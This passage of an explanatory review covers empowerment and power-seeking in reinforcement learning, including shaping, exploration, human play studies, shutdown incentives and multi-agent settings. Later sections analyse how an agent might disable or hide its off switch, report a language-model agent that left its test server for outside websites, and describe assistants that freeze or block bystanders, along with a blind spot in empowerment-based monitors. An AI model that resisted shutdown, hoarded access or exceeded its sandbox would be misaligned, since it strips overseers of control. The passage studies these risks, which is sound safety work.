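Moving to the junction earns a bonus, moving away brings a penalty of about the same size, and waiting there brings a very small penalty. If empowerment counts as zero after an episode ends, all the terms in the discounted sum of these bonuses cancel except −βE(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. The bonus therefore can't change which behaviour is best, although it can change how quickly the agent learns it. Andrew Ng and colleagues proved this in 1999 for all bonuses of this form, called potential-based reward shaping. Kobayashi warns that other bonuses may lead the agent to a final policy the designer didn't intend.

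A designer can also use separate policies for gaining control and using it. The two-policy method of *Scaling Empowered Agents* already switches from finding a good position to practising skills after a fixed number of steps. If a policy trained only on the task took over at that point, no policy would have to trade empowerment against task reward, though the designer would still have to decide when to switch.

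In 2020 Nicola Catenacci Volpi and Daniel Polani proposed goal-directed empowerment, which includes the task in the calculation of empowerment. This could help when an agent has to reach a goal by a deadline. Suppose it counts only the outcomes from which it could still get there in time. Early on, nearly every outcome counts, so the agent prefers open ground. As the deadline approaches, only outcomes near the goal still count, so it prefers positions closer to the goal. Unlike ordinary empowerment, which needs no task, this method requires the agent to know its goal and how long it takes to get there.

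*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* suggests changing the environment instead, because changes to the agent probably can't stop it from fixating on a controllable object. Each action would use energy, and low energy would make the agent's actions less reliable, which would lower its empowerment and give it a reason to recharge. The article proposes experiments with such limits but doesn't report any. An energy limit can make an agent leave its position, as it did in the four-room world, but the trips help with the designer's task only if the task lies on the way.

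### Combining reward and control

Leibfried, Pascual-Díaz and Grau-Moya (2019), in *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment*, put both aims into one objective. The agent maximises the expected discounted sum of

αr(s, a) + β ln [p(a | s, s′) / π(a | s)]

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the agent chooses action a in state s, and p(a | s, s′) is the probability that it chose a, given that it then arrived in s′. The weights α and β set the importance of reward and control. On average, the logarithm equals the mutual information between the agent's action and the next state under its current policy. This is the agent's effective empowerment over one step, so it has to vary its actions to earn the bonus.

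In ordinary reinforcement learning, the value of a state is the reward for the best action plus the discounted value of the state that follows. This is Bellman's principle. In the combined version, the value is

V(s) = β ln Σₐ exp {[αr(s, a) + average over s′ of (β ln p(a | s, s′) + γV(s′))] / β}

The formula sums over actions instead of choosing the best one. As β approaches zero, the largest term dominates the sum and the formula becomes the ordinary one. The term ln p(a | s, s′) is zero if the agent's action can be identified from the next state, and negative if another action could have led there, so redundant and unreliable actions add less value.

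Suppose two actions reliably lead to different states of equal value, but one earns a reward of 1 and the other earns nothing. The agent picks the rewarded action 73% of the time when α and β are both 1, and 99.3% of the time when β is reduced to 0.2. It still uses both actions, but it uses the unrewarded one less often as β gets smaller.

Solving the equation is harder than usual because p depends on the policy and the best policy depends on p. Leibfried and colleagues alternate between updating p and updating the policy, as the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm does, then update the values and repeat. They prove that the optimal values are unique and that this procedure converges to them.

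They also show that replacing p with a uniform distribution gives a reward for varied actions, whatever their effects. That reward is the basis of soft actor-critic, a widely used learning algorithm. The combined objective instead rewards variety only when it affects what happens next.

In a grid world with a goal in the lower left, empowerment alone gave the highest values to the open upper right and low values to corners and dead ends. The highest values moved to the goal as the researchers increased the weight on the goal reward (α) and reduced the weight on empowerment (β). The two rewards can therefore lead an agent in opposite directions, even in a simple world.

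Leibfried and colleagues tested two learning methods on simulated pendulums and robots, with ten training runs per experiment. The first used the combined objective. The second learned the empowerment of each state separately and added it to the task reward, which risks stalling. On the pendulum tasks, both methods initially learned faster than three standard algorithms.

Results on the robots were mixed. The combined objective sped up early learning on a four-legged robot, and the added reward helped soft actor-critic on a one-legged hopper and a humanoid. The combined method beat two of the standard algorithms on every task except the hopper, but neither it nor the added reward consistently improved on plain soft actor-critic. Leibfried and colleagues attribute this inconsistency to tasks that reward states with low empowerment. They consider changing the balance during training the most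 promising next step, but did not test it.

Both methods count control one step at a time, which can miss control that takes several actions. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of an agent that makes two binary choices and then sees only whether they differed. If it makes the first choice at random and doesn't remember it, neither choice alone gives any information about the result, even though the two together determine it and so give 1 bit.

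### Whether empowerment makes an agent explore

An agent that prefers states where it knows it has control may never discover better ones. Suppose a machine has eight buttons, each with a different result, and the agent hasn't tried any of them. If it assumes that an untested button gives one of the eight results at random, it estimates its empowerment at 0 bits. Once it learns that the first button always gives the same result, the estimate rises to 0.72 bits. It reaches 3 bits only after the agent has tested all eight. If the agent is already at a familiar machine that gives it 2 bits of empowerment, it has no reason to go to the new one, even though the new one would eventually give it 3.

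If the agent instead assumes that every untested button has its own reliable result, it estimates the new machine's empowerment at 3 bits from the start and goes to try it. The pendulum agent that had to learn its own model relied on a similarly optimistic assumption. But the agent then explores because of its assumption about untested actions, which isn't part of the definition of empowerment.

Researchers have disagreed for years about whether seeking empowerment leads an agent to explore. Jürgen Schmidhuber objected in 2010 that empowerment research assumed an accurate model of the world and gave the agent no reason to improve it, according to *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (Massari, Biehl and colleagues, 2021). Salge and colleagues later speculated that seeking control could lead an agent to explore, because it needs an accurate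 model to control what it senses. *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) still finds that empowerment-maximising agents often assume a fixed model and neglect how exploration could change it.

Massari and colleagues tested the question in three small grid worlds with doors, keys and a single reward for reaching the goal. Their empowerment-inspired agent trained two networks to predict its next observation, only one of which received the agent's action as an input. The bonus was the difference between their errors, so it was high when including the action improved the prediction. A "curious" agent instead earned a bonus for observations that its network compressed poorly, which are usually unfamiliar ones. The table shows the average number of steps before each agent solved the task reliably, over ten runs.

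| World | No bonus | Curious | Empowerment-inspired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three rooms with closed doors | 6.7 million | 0.33 million | 0.67 million |
| Locked door and key | 2.8 million | 1.2 million | 2.7 million |
| Corridor with key and ball | 0.25 million | 0.28 million | 0.21 million |

The benefit was clearest in the first world, where both bonuses greatly sped up learning, curiosity more than empowerment. In the second, no difference was statistically significant until Massari and colleagues removed one unusual run, after which the curious agent learned faster than the other two. In the third, the empowerment-inspired agent learned fastest.

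The evidence for that last advantage over the agent with no bonus is weak. Massari and colleagues used one-sided tests and chose the direction after looking at the results. The reported p-value of 0.041 would be 0.082 in a two-sided test, above their threshold of 0.05. They also tuned the networks and bonus weights by hand for each world.

The bonus measures how much the agent's actual actions reveal about its next observation, and its link to empowerment depends on several assumptions, so the results don't show that seeking highly empowered states leads to exploration. The bonus also suits these tasks especially well, because opening a door or picking up a key is both a visible effect of an action and a step towards the goal. The researchers multiplied the bonus by 0.0001 or less, so it was unlikely to outweigh the reward of 1 for finishing.

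### Choosing which actions to try

Kobayashi keeps empowerment out of the reward. The agent uses soft actor-critic to learn its policy from the task. While gathering experience, it samples several candidate actions from that policy and scores each by how much its predicted result differs from what the agent would expect without knowing the action. A single setting determines how strongly the agent favours high-scoring actions. In the final evaluation, the agent follows the learned policy without these scores, so empowerment can't make it stall.

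The best setting depended on the task.

| Task | What worked best |
|---|---|
| Keep a pole balanced, starting from balance | Ignoring the scores |
| Move a point to a target from a random start | Always taking the highest-scoring action |
| Make a two-legged walker run | Always taking the highest-scoring action |
| Make a cheetah-like robot run | Varying the setting between episodes |
| Make a four-legged robot walk | Ignoring the scores |

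The trade-off is clearest in the first two tasks, which had 50 training runs per setting. Using the scores more strongly generally improved performance when the agent had to find a target, but harmed it when the agent started in the right place and only had to stay there. The other three tasks had only eight runs each. Varying the setting between episodes was a reasonable compromise across them, while a fixed intermediate setting did poorly overall.

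Kobayashi didn't compare the method with an agent that received empowerment as a reward. The experiments show that the scores can help an agent choose what to try, but not that this works better than adding them to the reward. The scores also reflect errors in the agent's model. Kobayashi acknowledges that such errors may draw the agent towards actions with uncertain results, so some of the exploration could come from something closer to curiosity.

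In 2021 Philip Becker-Ehmck and colleagues proposed rewarding gains in empowerment. The eight-button machine shows how this could encourage exploration. If the agent earned a reward whenever its estimate of its empowerment rose, it would earn 0.72 for learning about the first button and 3 in total for testing all eight. It would then earn nothing more there, so this reward would give it no incentive to stay. But the agent would still need a reason to press the first button, such as an expectation that testing new things usually brings a reward.

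### How people explore

People explore games without being rewarded for it, and two studies examined whether empowerment helps explain how. Brändle, Stocks and colleagues (2023), in *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game*, analysed data from 29,493 players of *Little Alchemy 2*. Players start with four elements and combine them two at a time to make new objects, up to a total of 720. The first four elements allow only ten combinations, counting each element with itself, but 720 objects would allow nearly 260,000, so trying every combination soon becomes impractical.

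Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2026) summarise the finding in *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration* as players trying to maximise empowerment by creating elements that made more combinations available. The large number of players makes a chance result unlikely, but their choices could have other explanations. A player who wants to complete the collection also needs elements that combine with many others. And since players can't know in advance how many combinations an element allows, they may be choosing elements that are useful in real life.

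Lidayan and colleagues studied 26 children aged 8 to 12 and 24 young adults in a simplified version of Crafter, the survival game described earlier. Participants played for up to 20 minutes, with no stated goal or visible score. The children averaged over 1,300 actions and the adults over 2,700. For comparison, the researchers trained 13 agents on each of three rewards: visiting varied states, reaching unfamiliar ones, and unlocking the game's achievements. Each agent trained for a million steps.

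Adults explored further than the agents trained on either intrinsic reward. Adults who unlocked more achievements also had higher state entropy, empowerment and information gain, which this study measures by how often a player tried new combinations of state and action. Children's overall achievement scores correlated with entropy and empowerment but not with information gain. One explanation Lidayan and colleagues offer is that a player can try many unfamiliar actions that have no effect.

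The link with information gain is less settled than the others. The study's 2025 preprint, *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, has the same numbers of participants but reports no significant correlation between information gain and exploration scores for either age group.

The link with empowerment may come partly from how the researchers measured it. They calculated one-step empowerment from each player's recorded actions, treated the results of untested actions as random, and added up the values for all states. A player's total therefore rises as they try more things and discover more states they can control. Achievements in Crafter mark changes that players can control, so players who unlock more of them will tend to have a higher total, whether or not they were seeking control.

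The same measure could also explain why entropy rose quickly and then levelled off while empowerment kept rising steadily. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that agents might benefit from pursuing entropy early and empowerment later, but the two curves can have different shapes even if a player's motivation never changes. If a player divides their time equally among 16 states, each with 1 bit of empowerment, entropy is 4 bits and total empowerment is 16 bits. With 32 such states, entropy rises only to 5 bits, while total empowerment doubles to 32.

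Another reason for caution is that agents trained with a reward for reaching unfamiliar states had higher empowerment than the children, although they weren't rewarded for control. Lidayan and colleagues didn't train an agent to seek empowerment, because of the computation required, so they couldn't test whether such an agent would explore more like a person.

People also bring knowledge and goals to a game. The agents had far more time to practise but started from scratch, while even a child who has never seen Crafter knows what an axe is for. Lidayan and colleagues recorded what participants said to themselves as they played. Among the ten children who spoke enough to analyse, those who mentioned goals more often reached more achievements per episode, with a correlation of 0.80. The group is very small, and children more absorbed in the game may simply have talked more about what they wanted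 to do. Still, a child who says "I need to mine some stuff" may be pursuing a particular goal and gaining options only as a side effect.

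## Power-seeking, shutdown and other agents

An empowerment-maximising agent seeks options for their own sake. An agent with an ordinary goal may seek them too, because many goals are easier to reach from a position with many options. Stephen Omohundro, Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell have argued that highly intelligent agents would therefore tend to seek power, possibly over people. Others, including Yann LeCun and Steven Pinker, think that people who worry about this are projecting human instincts onto machines. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) approached the dispute mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, asking for how many reward functions the best policy keeps options open.

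### Why most goals favour more options

Suppose a robot is at a fork. The left path leads to room A, and the right path leads to a hall with doors to rooms B and C. The robot can't leave a room once it has entered, and it earns that room's reward at every step from then on. If the three rewards are 1, 2 and 3, there are six ways to assign them to the rooms. Room A has the highest reward in two of the six, so going left is best in those two and going right is best in the other four.

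The result doesn't depend on the particular reward values. Whenever an assignment of rewards makes the left path best, swapping the rewards of A and B makes the right path best, so the left path is best in at most half of the assignments.

Turner and colleagues prove the same for much larger worlds. By "most" reward functions, they mean that for any reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements favour one action as favour the other. This holds when the options that follow the first action include a copy of those that follow the second, with only the states relabelled. If the agent discounts future rewards, the copy has to match step by step, which is a strict condition. If it maximises its average reward over an unlimited time, only the states or cycles where it can end up have to match.

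Shutdown is a state with no way out, like room A. Suppose a robot could instead end up in any of 1,000 other places, and every outcome has a different reward. Being off is then the best outcome in only one of every 1,001 ways of assigning those rewards to outcomes. Turner and colleagues conclude that agents maximising average reward tend to avoid shutdown. In their example, Pac-Man is about to run into a ghost, and most reward functions favour turning away, even though most of them have nothing to do with the game's score.

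These agents value options only as a means to reward. Once the robot at the fork knows the rewards, it goes to the best room and gives up its other options. An empowerment-maximising agent that could wait at the fork would stay there, because from there it can still reach all three rooms.

Keeping more options is sometimes the wrong choice for an agent with a goal. In another example by Turner and colleagues, going north keeps three final places within reach, while going north-east keeps only two of them. When rewards are random, going north-east is better two-thirds of the time, because the best place is usually one of those two and going north first would be a detour. An empowerment-maximising agent with a long enough horizon would always go north.

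The theorems apply to optimal policies in worlds with finitely many states, all visible to the agent. Learned policies are rarely optimal, and in most real tasks the agent can see only part of the world. The theorems also give every rearrangement of the rewards equal weight, whereas designers try to choose a good reward function. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to generalise, but say they haven't proved that superintelligent AI agents would seek power.

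### How POWER differs from empowerment

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They measure it with a quantity they call POWER:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [V\*(s) − R(s)]

R is a reward function drawn from a chosen distribution, and V\*(s) is the largest discounted reward the agent could collect from state s under R. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent gets the reward of its current state whatever it does next. The factor in front turns the total into an average reward per step.

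If each of the agent's next moves leads to a final state, POWER is the average reward of the agent's best choice. With independent rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, an agent that can choose among k certain outcomes has a POWER of k/(k + 1), the average highest value among k random draws. An agent that is off has only one outcome, so its POWER is 0.5, the average reward for being off, and its empowerment is zero.

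POWER and empowerment can rank two states in opposite orders. This can happen when one state offers two outcomes, either of which the agent can reach with certainty, and the other offers four, where the agent reaches the outcome it chooses with probability 0.7 and otherwise ends at one of the other three at random.

| | Two certain outcomes | Four outcomes, 70% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment (bits) | 1 | 0.64 |
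| POWER | 0.667 | 0.680 |

In the state with four outcomes, the agent aims for the best one. Its average reward is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.68, where 0.8 is the average of the highest of the four rewards and 2 is the average of their sum. POWER is higher with four outcomes whenever they are more than 67% reliable, but empowerment is higher only above about 81%. As with the unreliable skills in an earlier section, this is because errors reduce information more than they reduce returns.

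The two measures also imply different attitudes to risk. To go from eight options to sixteen, the greedy empowerment-maximising agent would accept up to a 25% chance of death. An agent that chose its next state by POWER would accept only up to about 12%, because the best of sixteen rewards is only slightly better on average than the best of eight. This comparison depends on the reward distribution, and extra options would be worth more if rewards had no upper limit.

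Turner and colleagues criticise empowerment for measuring only an agent's control over where it ends up after a fixed horizon. In one of their examples, a state's empowerment alternates as the horizon switches between odd and even numbers of steps. The measure also leaves out how much choice the agent has along the way. Suppose a traveller can have lunch in either of two towns and spend the night in either of two others. On one map, the lunch stop determines where the traveller sleeps, while on another, both choices are free. Empowerment is 1 bit on both maps, whether the horizon is one stop or two. But if each town has a random reward between 0 and 1, the best route has an average total reward of 1.33 when both choices are free and 1.23 when they are linked.

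They acknowledge that empowerment could instead account for whole paths, as the definition by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues later did. Under that definition, the traveller has 2 bits with free choices and 1 bit without. Empowerment is also easier to apply in continuous worlds. Ji and colleagues point out that the usual ways of identifying states with many options, including Turner and colleagues' approach, are well defined only for discrete states and actions.

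POWER assumes that the agent can find the best policy for every goal. Turner and colleagues note that a person could follow a policy that picks the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that the person has the power to win. They therefore define a second version that uses only the policies the agent would actually follow for each goal. The two versions differ much as potential and effective empowerment do.

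### Whether an empowerment-maximising agent would resist shutdown

For an agent with an ordinary goal, avoiding shutdown is a tendency that depends on the reward function. For an empowerment-maximising agent, it follows from the objective itself if four premises hold:

1. Shutdown would leave the agent with less empowerment than it would otherwise have.
2. The agent can predict that shutdown may happen.
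3. The agent has an action that makes shutdown less likely.
4. The empowerment it would save outweighs everything that the action costs it.

Suppose an agent has eight options, but there is a 20% chance that its operator will shut it down before it can act, whatever it does. As on the windy bridge, its empowerment is 2.4 bits instead of 3. A greedy agent that could disable the switch would do so, even if this left it with only six options (2.58 bits). It would have no such reason to disable a switch that only it could use, because shutting itself down would be one more option, like the jump from the clifftop.

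Shutdown reduces empowerment less if it is temporary. With γ at 0.99, an agent that spends ten steps off and then returns to the same position loses about 10% of its discounted total, whereas an agent that never comes back loses all of it. A reliable promise to switch the agent on again therefore weakens its reason to resist but doesn't remove it. Turner and colleagues similarly show that if an agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ. A far-sighted agent therefore has much more to lose from changes it can't reverse.

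A short horizon limits how early the agent reacts. If its operator needs 20 steps to reach the switch, an agent that looks only five steps ahead does not react at first. It may still react once the operator is close, but it has no reason to prepare long before then, such as by hiding the switch. This protection is weaker for an agent that maximises a discounted sum of empowerment, because when γ is close to 1 the agent accounts for later losses even if its horizon is short.

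An agent also can't resist a shutdown it doesn't foresee. If it learns from experience, it needs some experience of shutdown, or knowledge from elsewhere, to predict what the switch does. This safeguard depends on a gap in the agent's model, which a better model might close.

Restricting what counts as an outcome removes any direct reward for controlling the operator or the switch, but the agent can still have an incentive to avoid shutdown. For the simulated ant, only the position of a ball counted, yet switching the ant off would still end all its control over the ball. Separately, hiding the switch from the agent's sensors could stop the agent from connecting the switch with its loss of control.

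Giving empowerment a small weight β in the reward weakens the agent's incentive to resist shutdown, but the task may also provide one, because an agent that earns a task reward at every step loses that reward when it is off. If the designer instead rewards changes in empowerment, as described in the previous section, the bonuses add up to the same total whether or not the agent avoids shutdown. Empowerment then gives the agent no lasting reason to resist, though the task still might.

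All of these conclusions come from theory. Guckelsberger and Salge inferred from the definition of empowerment that a robot maintaining its empowerment would try to prevent being switched off, and the shutdown result of Turner and colleagues is a theorem. In the experiments described earlier, simulated agents avoided lava, predators and falls, but none faced an operator with an off switch. Resisting a person would also require the agent to predict what the person will do.

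Unlike an unrestricted desire for power, empowerment also has an upper limit. Once an agent can reliably reach every outcome that its sensors can distinguish, it gains no more empowerment by taking over more of its surroundings. But the limit doesn't make the agent more willing to accept shutdown, because an agent at the limit would lose the most empowerment by being shut down.

### Measuring the empowerment of language-model agents

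A language-model agent is a program that uses a text-generating model to choose actions, such as clicking a link or filling in a form. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, measured how much control such agents exert. They left training agents to seek empowerment to future work.

The EELMA method estimates effective empowerment from recordings of an agent's actions and the text it received in response. It converts the text into lists of numbers, so that different descriptions of the same situation can get similar values. It then learns two scores for how well a later observation fits the current one, one that takes the agent's action into account and one that ignores it. The estimate is the average difference between these scores.

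Song and colleagues first tested the method on text versions of a grid world and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between rods, because they could also calculate empowerment directly in both. The estimates ranked states in a similar order to the calculated values, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.94. Agents in the grid had the least empowerment when fixed boxes enclosed them and the most when they could move the boxes. Removing the instruction to reason step by step reduced empowerment from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the puzzle, and performance fell too.

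EELMA's empowerment estimates correlated strongly with task performance on three of the four sites tested in WebArena, a set of realistic test websites. The exception was the shopping site, where tasks often required reasoning about prices. When all the results were pooled, the correlation was only 0.39, but still higher than for simpler measures such as the number of different states the agent visited.

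A high empowerment score can be hard to interpret, as two failures show. On a copy of Reddit, one model scored high despite doing badly at its tasks, because in 40% of its attempts it left the test server and went to outside websites, including the real Reddit. In a customer-service test where every model usually failed, the smaller models had higher empowerment because they invented invalid commands, which produced a variety of error messages. Both behaviours raised the score, although leaving the test server matters for safety and producing error messages usually doesn't.

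In the experiment closest to power-seeking, an agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page and use them to log in to an online shop's administration panel. GPT-4o with a short memory succeeded in 137 of 182 attempts. The average empowerment estimate was 0.27 bits for typing valid login details and −0.09 bits for invalid ones. True empowerment can't be negative, so the negative value is an approximation error. The difference wasn't statistically significant for usernames alone, possibly because a valid username gives no access without the password.

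Song and colleagues suggest using such estimates of empowerment to flag moments when an agent gains access to more than its operators intended, without listing those moments in advance. They add that an agent with high empowerment isn't necessarily seeking power. In this experiment, the agent had to log in to do the task, so gaining access didn't indicate an unwanted motive.

A monitor based on effective empowerment could also miss an agent that collects options without using them. Suppose an agent always logs in by the same steps and then does nothing. Its actions never vary, so its effective empowerment is zero, although it could now do far more than before. Detecting this would require estimating its potential empowerment. Song and colleagues also acknowledge that their measure doesn't capture indirect influence over others' beliefs and decisions.

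### Several agents in one world

When several agents share a world, the result of one agent's action depends on what the others do. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* points out that the single-agent definition of empowerment doesn't extend directly to this case. The stairwell lamp from the first section, which is lit when its two switches are in different positions, shows why. Two agents now control one switch each. They set their switches at the same time and sense only the light. In the table, an agent that varies its switch chooses each position with equal probability.

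| What the agents do | Control exerted by A and B (bits) | Potential empowerment of A and B (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Both leave their switches alone | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| A varies its switch, B leaves its own alone | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Both vary their switches | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

The light has only two states, so the two agents together can exert at most 1 bit of control over it, and they compete for that control. If both vary their switches, neither has any control. This is an equilibrium, because neither can improve its own result by changing its behaviour alone. The agents would do better to take turns, with one leaving its switch alone while the other controls the light.

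Potential empowerment doesn't have to be competitive, since both agents can have 1 bit as long as neither uses its switch. But some options can't be shared even when nobody uses them. If a locked room has one key and only one agent can hold it, taking the key gives that agent more options and the other fewer. *Perception-action loops of multiple agents* extends the formal description of sensing and acting to shared environments and examines the effects of coordination.

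Other agents can also increase an agent's empowerment. Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv (2007), in *Maximization of Potential Information Flow as a Universal Utility for Collective Behaviour*, simulated two agents with rigid bodies that moved around a small grid and blocked each other. Their one-step empowerment rose with the amount of information they had about each other's position, but only if they could collide. An agent can affect where the other ends up by blocking it, and this counts as control if the first agent can see the result. Empowerment rose with body size at first, then fell when the bodies were so large that the agents could hardly move. The effect was tiny, with all values below 0.02 bits, partly because the calculation didn't take account of where the agents started.

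In a second experiment, Capdepuy and colleagues varied the number of agents on a grid and found that empowerment was highest at an intermediate density. Agents had little to affect when they had too few neighbours, and could barely move when they had too many.

They then let 1,000 agents seek empowerment selfishly on a 100-by-100 grid. Each agent sensed only how many agents were in the seven-by-seven square around it, and moved towards the readings that had offered the most control so far. After every million moves, the researchers recalculated how much control each reading offered. The agents formed dense clusters, some with a ring of agents around them. They also formed regular patterns and groups that alternated between high and low density. Each structure eventually gave way to another, because the agents' behaviour changed the surroundings in which they had learned what offered control.

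These agents could perceive only how many neighbours they had, so an agent with nobody nearby had nothing to control. If they had sensed their position instead, other agents would mostly have been obstacles. The clusters therefore don't show that selfish agents will generally gather or cooperate. Scarce resources can also increase competition, as in the simulations by Guckelsberger and Polani, where some agents died because there wasn't enough for all.

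### Raising people's empowerment instead

A designer can also reward a machine for increasing somebody else's empowerment. In 2017 Christoph Salge and Daniel Polani proposed empowerment as a replacement for Isaac Asimov's fictional three laws of robotics. Yuqing Du and colleagues in 2020 and Vivek Myers and colleagues in 2024 trained assistants to increase the effective empowerment of a simulated person. Such an assistant doesn't have to work out what the person wants, because more control should help with many different goals. Turner and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents that minimised a player's empowerment behaved like adversaries, while those that maximised it were helpful.

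An assistant that maximises a person's empowerment has some reason to keep its off switch working, because the switch gives the person one more option. But it can also have a reason to disable the switch. Suppose the person has eight options with the assistant's help and only two without it. A working switch raises the person's empowerment from 3 bits to 3.17, but using it permanently would reduce their empowerment to 1 bit. An assistant that expected the person to use the switch could therefore keep their empowerment higher by disabling it. It would have less reason to interfere if the person could easily turn it back on, because they would then lose much less by turning it off.

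Helping one person can also take options away from someone else. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studied this in five-by-five grids with walls and movable boxes, each containing a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander each walked towards their own goals and received new ones when they arrived. Yang and colleagues trained some assistants to increase the user's empowerment and others to infer the user's goal and help with it. They counted the bystander as disempowered if it had less empowerment with the trained assistant than with one that acted at random.

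The table gives the share of 100 randomly generated layouts in which this happened.

| What the assistant can do | Trained to increase the user's empowerment | Trained to help with the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push neighbouring boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull neighbouring boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistants did this in different ways. One pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. Another made a narrow passage out of boxes and stayed inside it. A third left a box in place when the bystander started in a corner behind it, because moving the box would not have helped the user. Assistants trained to help with the user's goal often froze the bystander for three steps at a time. Yang and colleagues suggest that these assistants treated the bystander's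 movements as interference, whereas the empowerment calculation already assumed that the bystander would move at random.

The 96% figure comes from the goal-inferring assistant. Among assistants with the same abilities, the one that increased the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander least often. The rates near 50% are also weaker evidence than they look. The paper's definition counts any decrease, however small, so an assistant that raised and lowered the bystander's empowerment equally often would have a rate of 50%. The measure also estimates only how much a person's next move affects their position three steps later, if everyone moves at random in the meantime, so it can miss control that a trained assistant would take away by reacting to what the bystander does.

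Yang and colleagues also tried rewarding the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment, using 110 other layouts in which people had to pick up a key before entering their goal. When the reward included only the user, the assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of these layouts, a much higher share than in the main experiment, so the layout matters. Adding the bystander to the reward increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. Across all 106, the bystander reached more goals and the user reached fewer.

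The sum gave both people equal weight, and Yang and colleagues say no choice of weights is objectively correct. With more bystanders, the assistant would also need to know which actions each of them can take.
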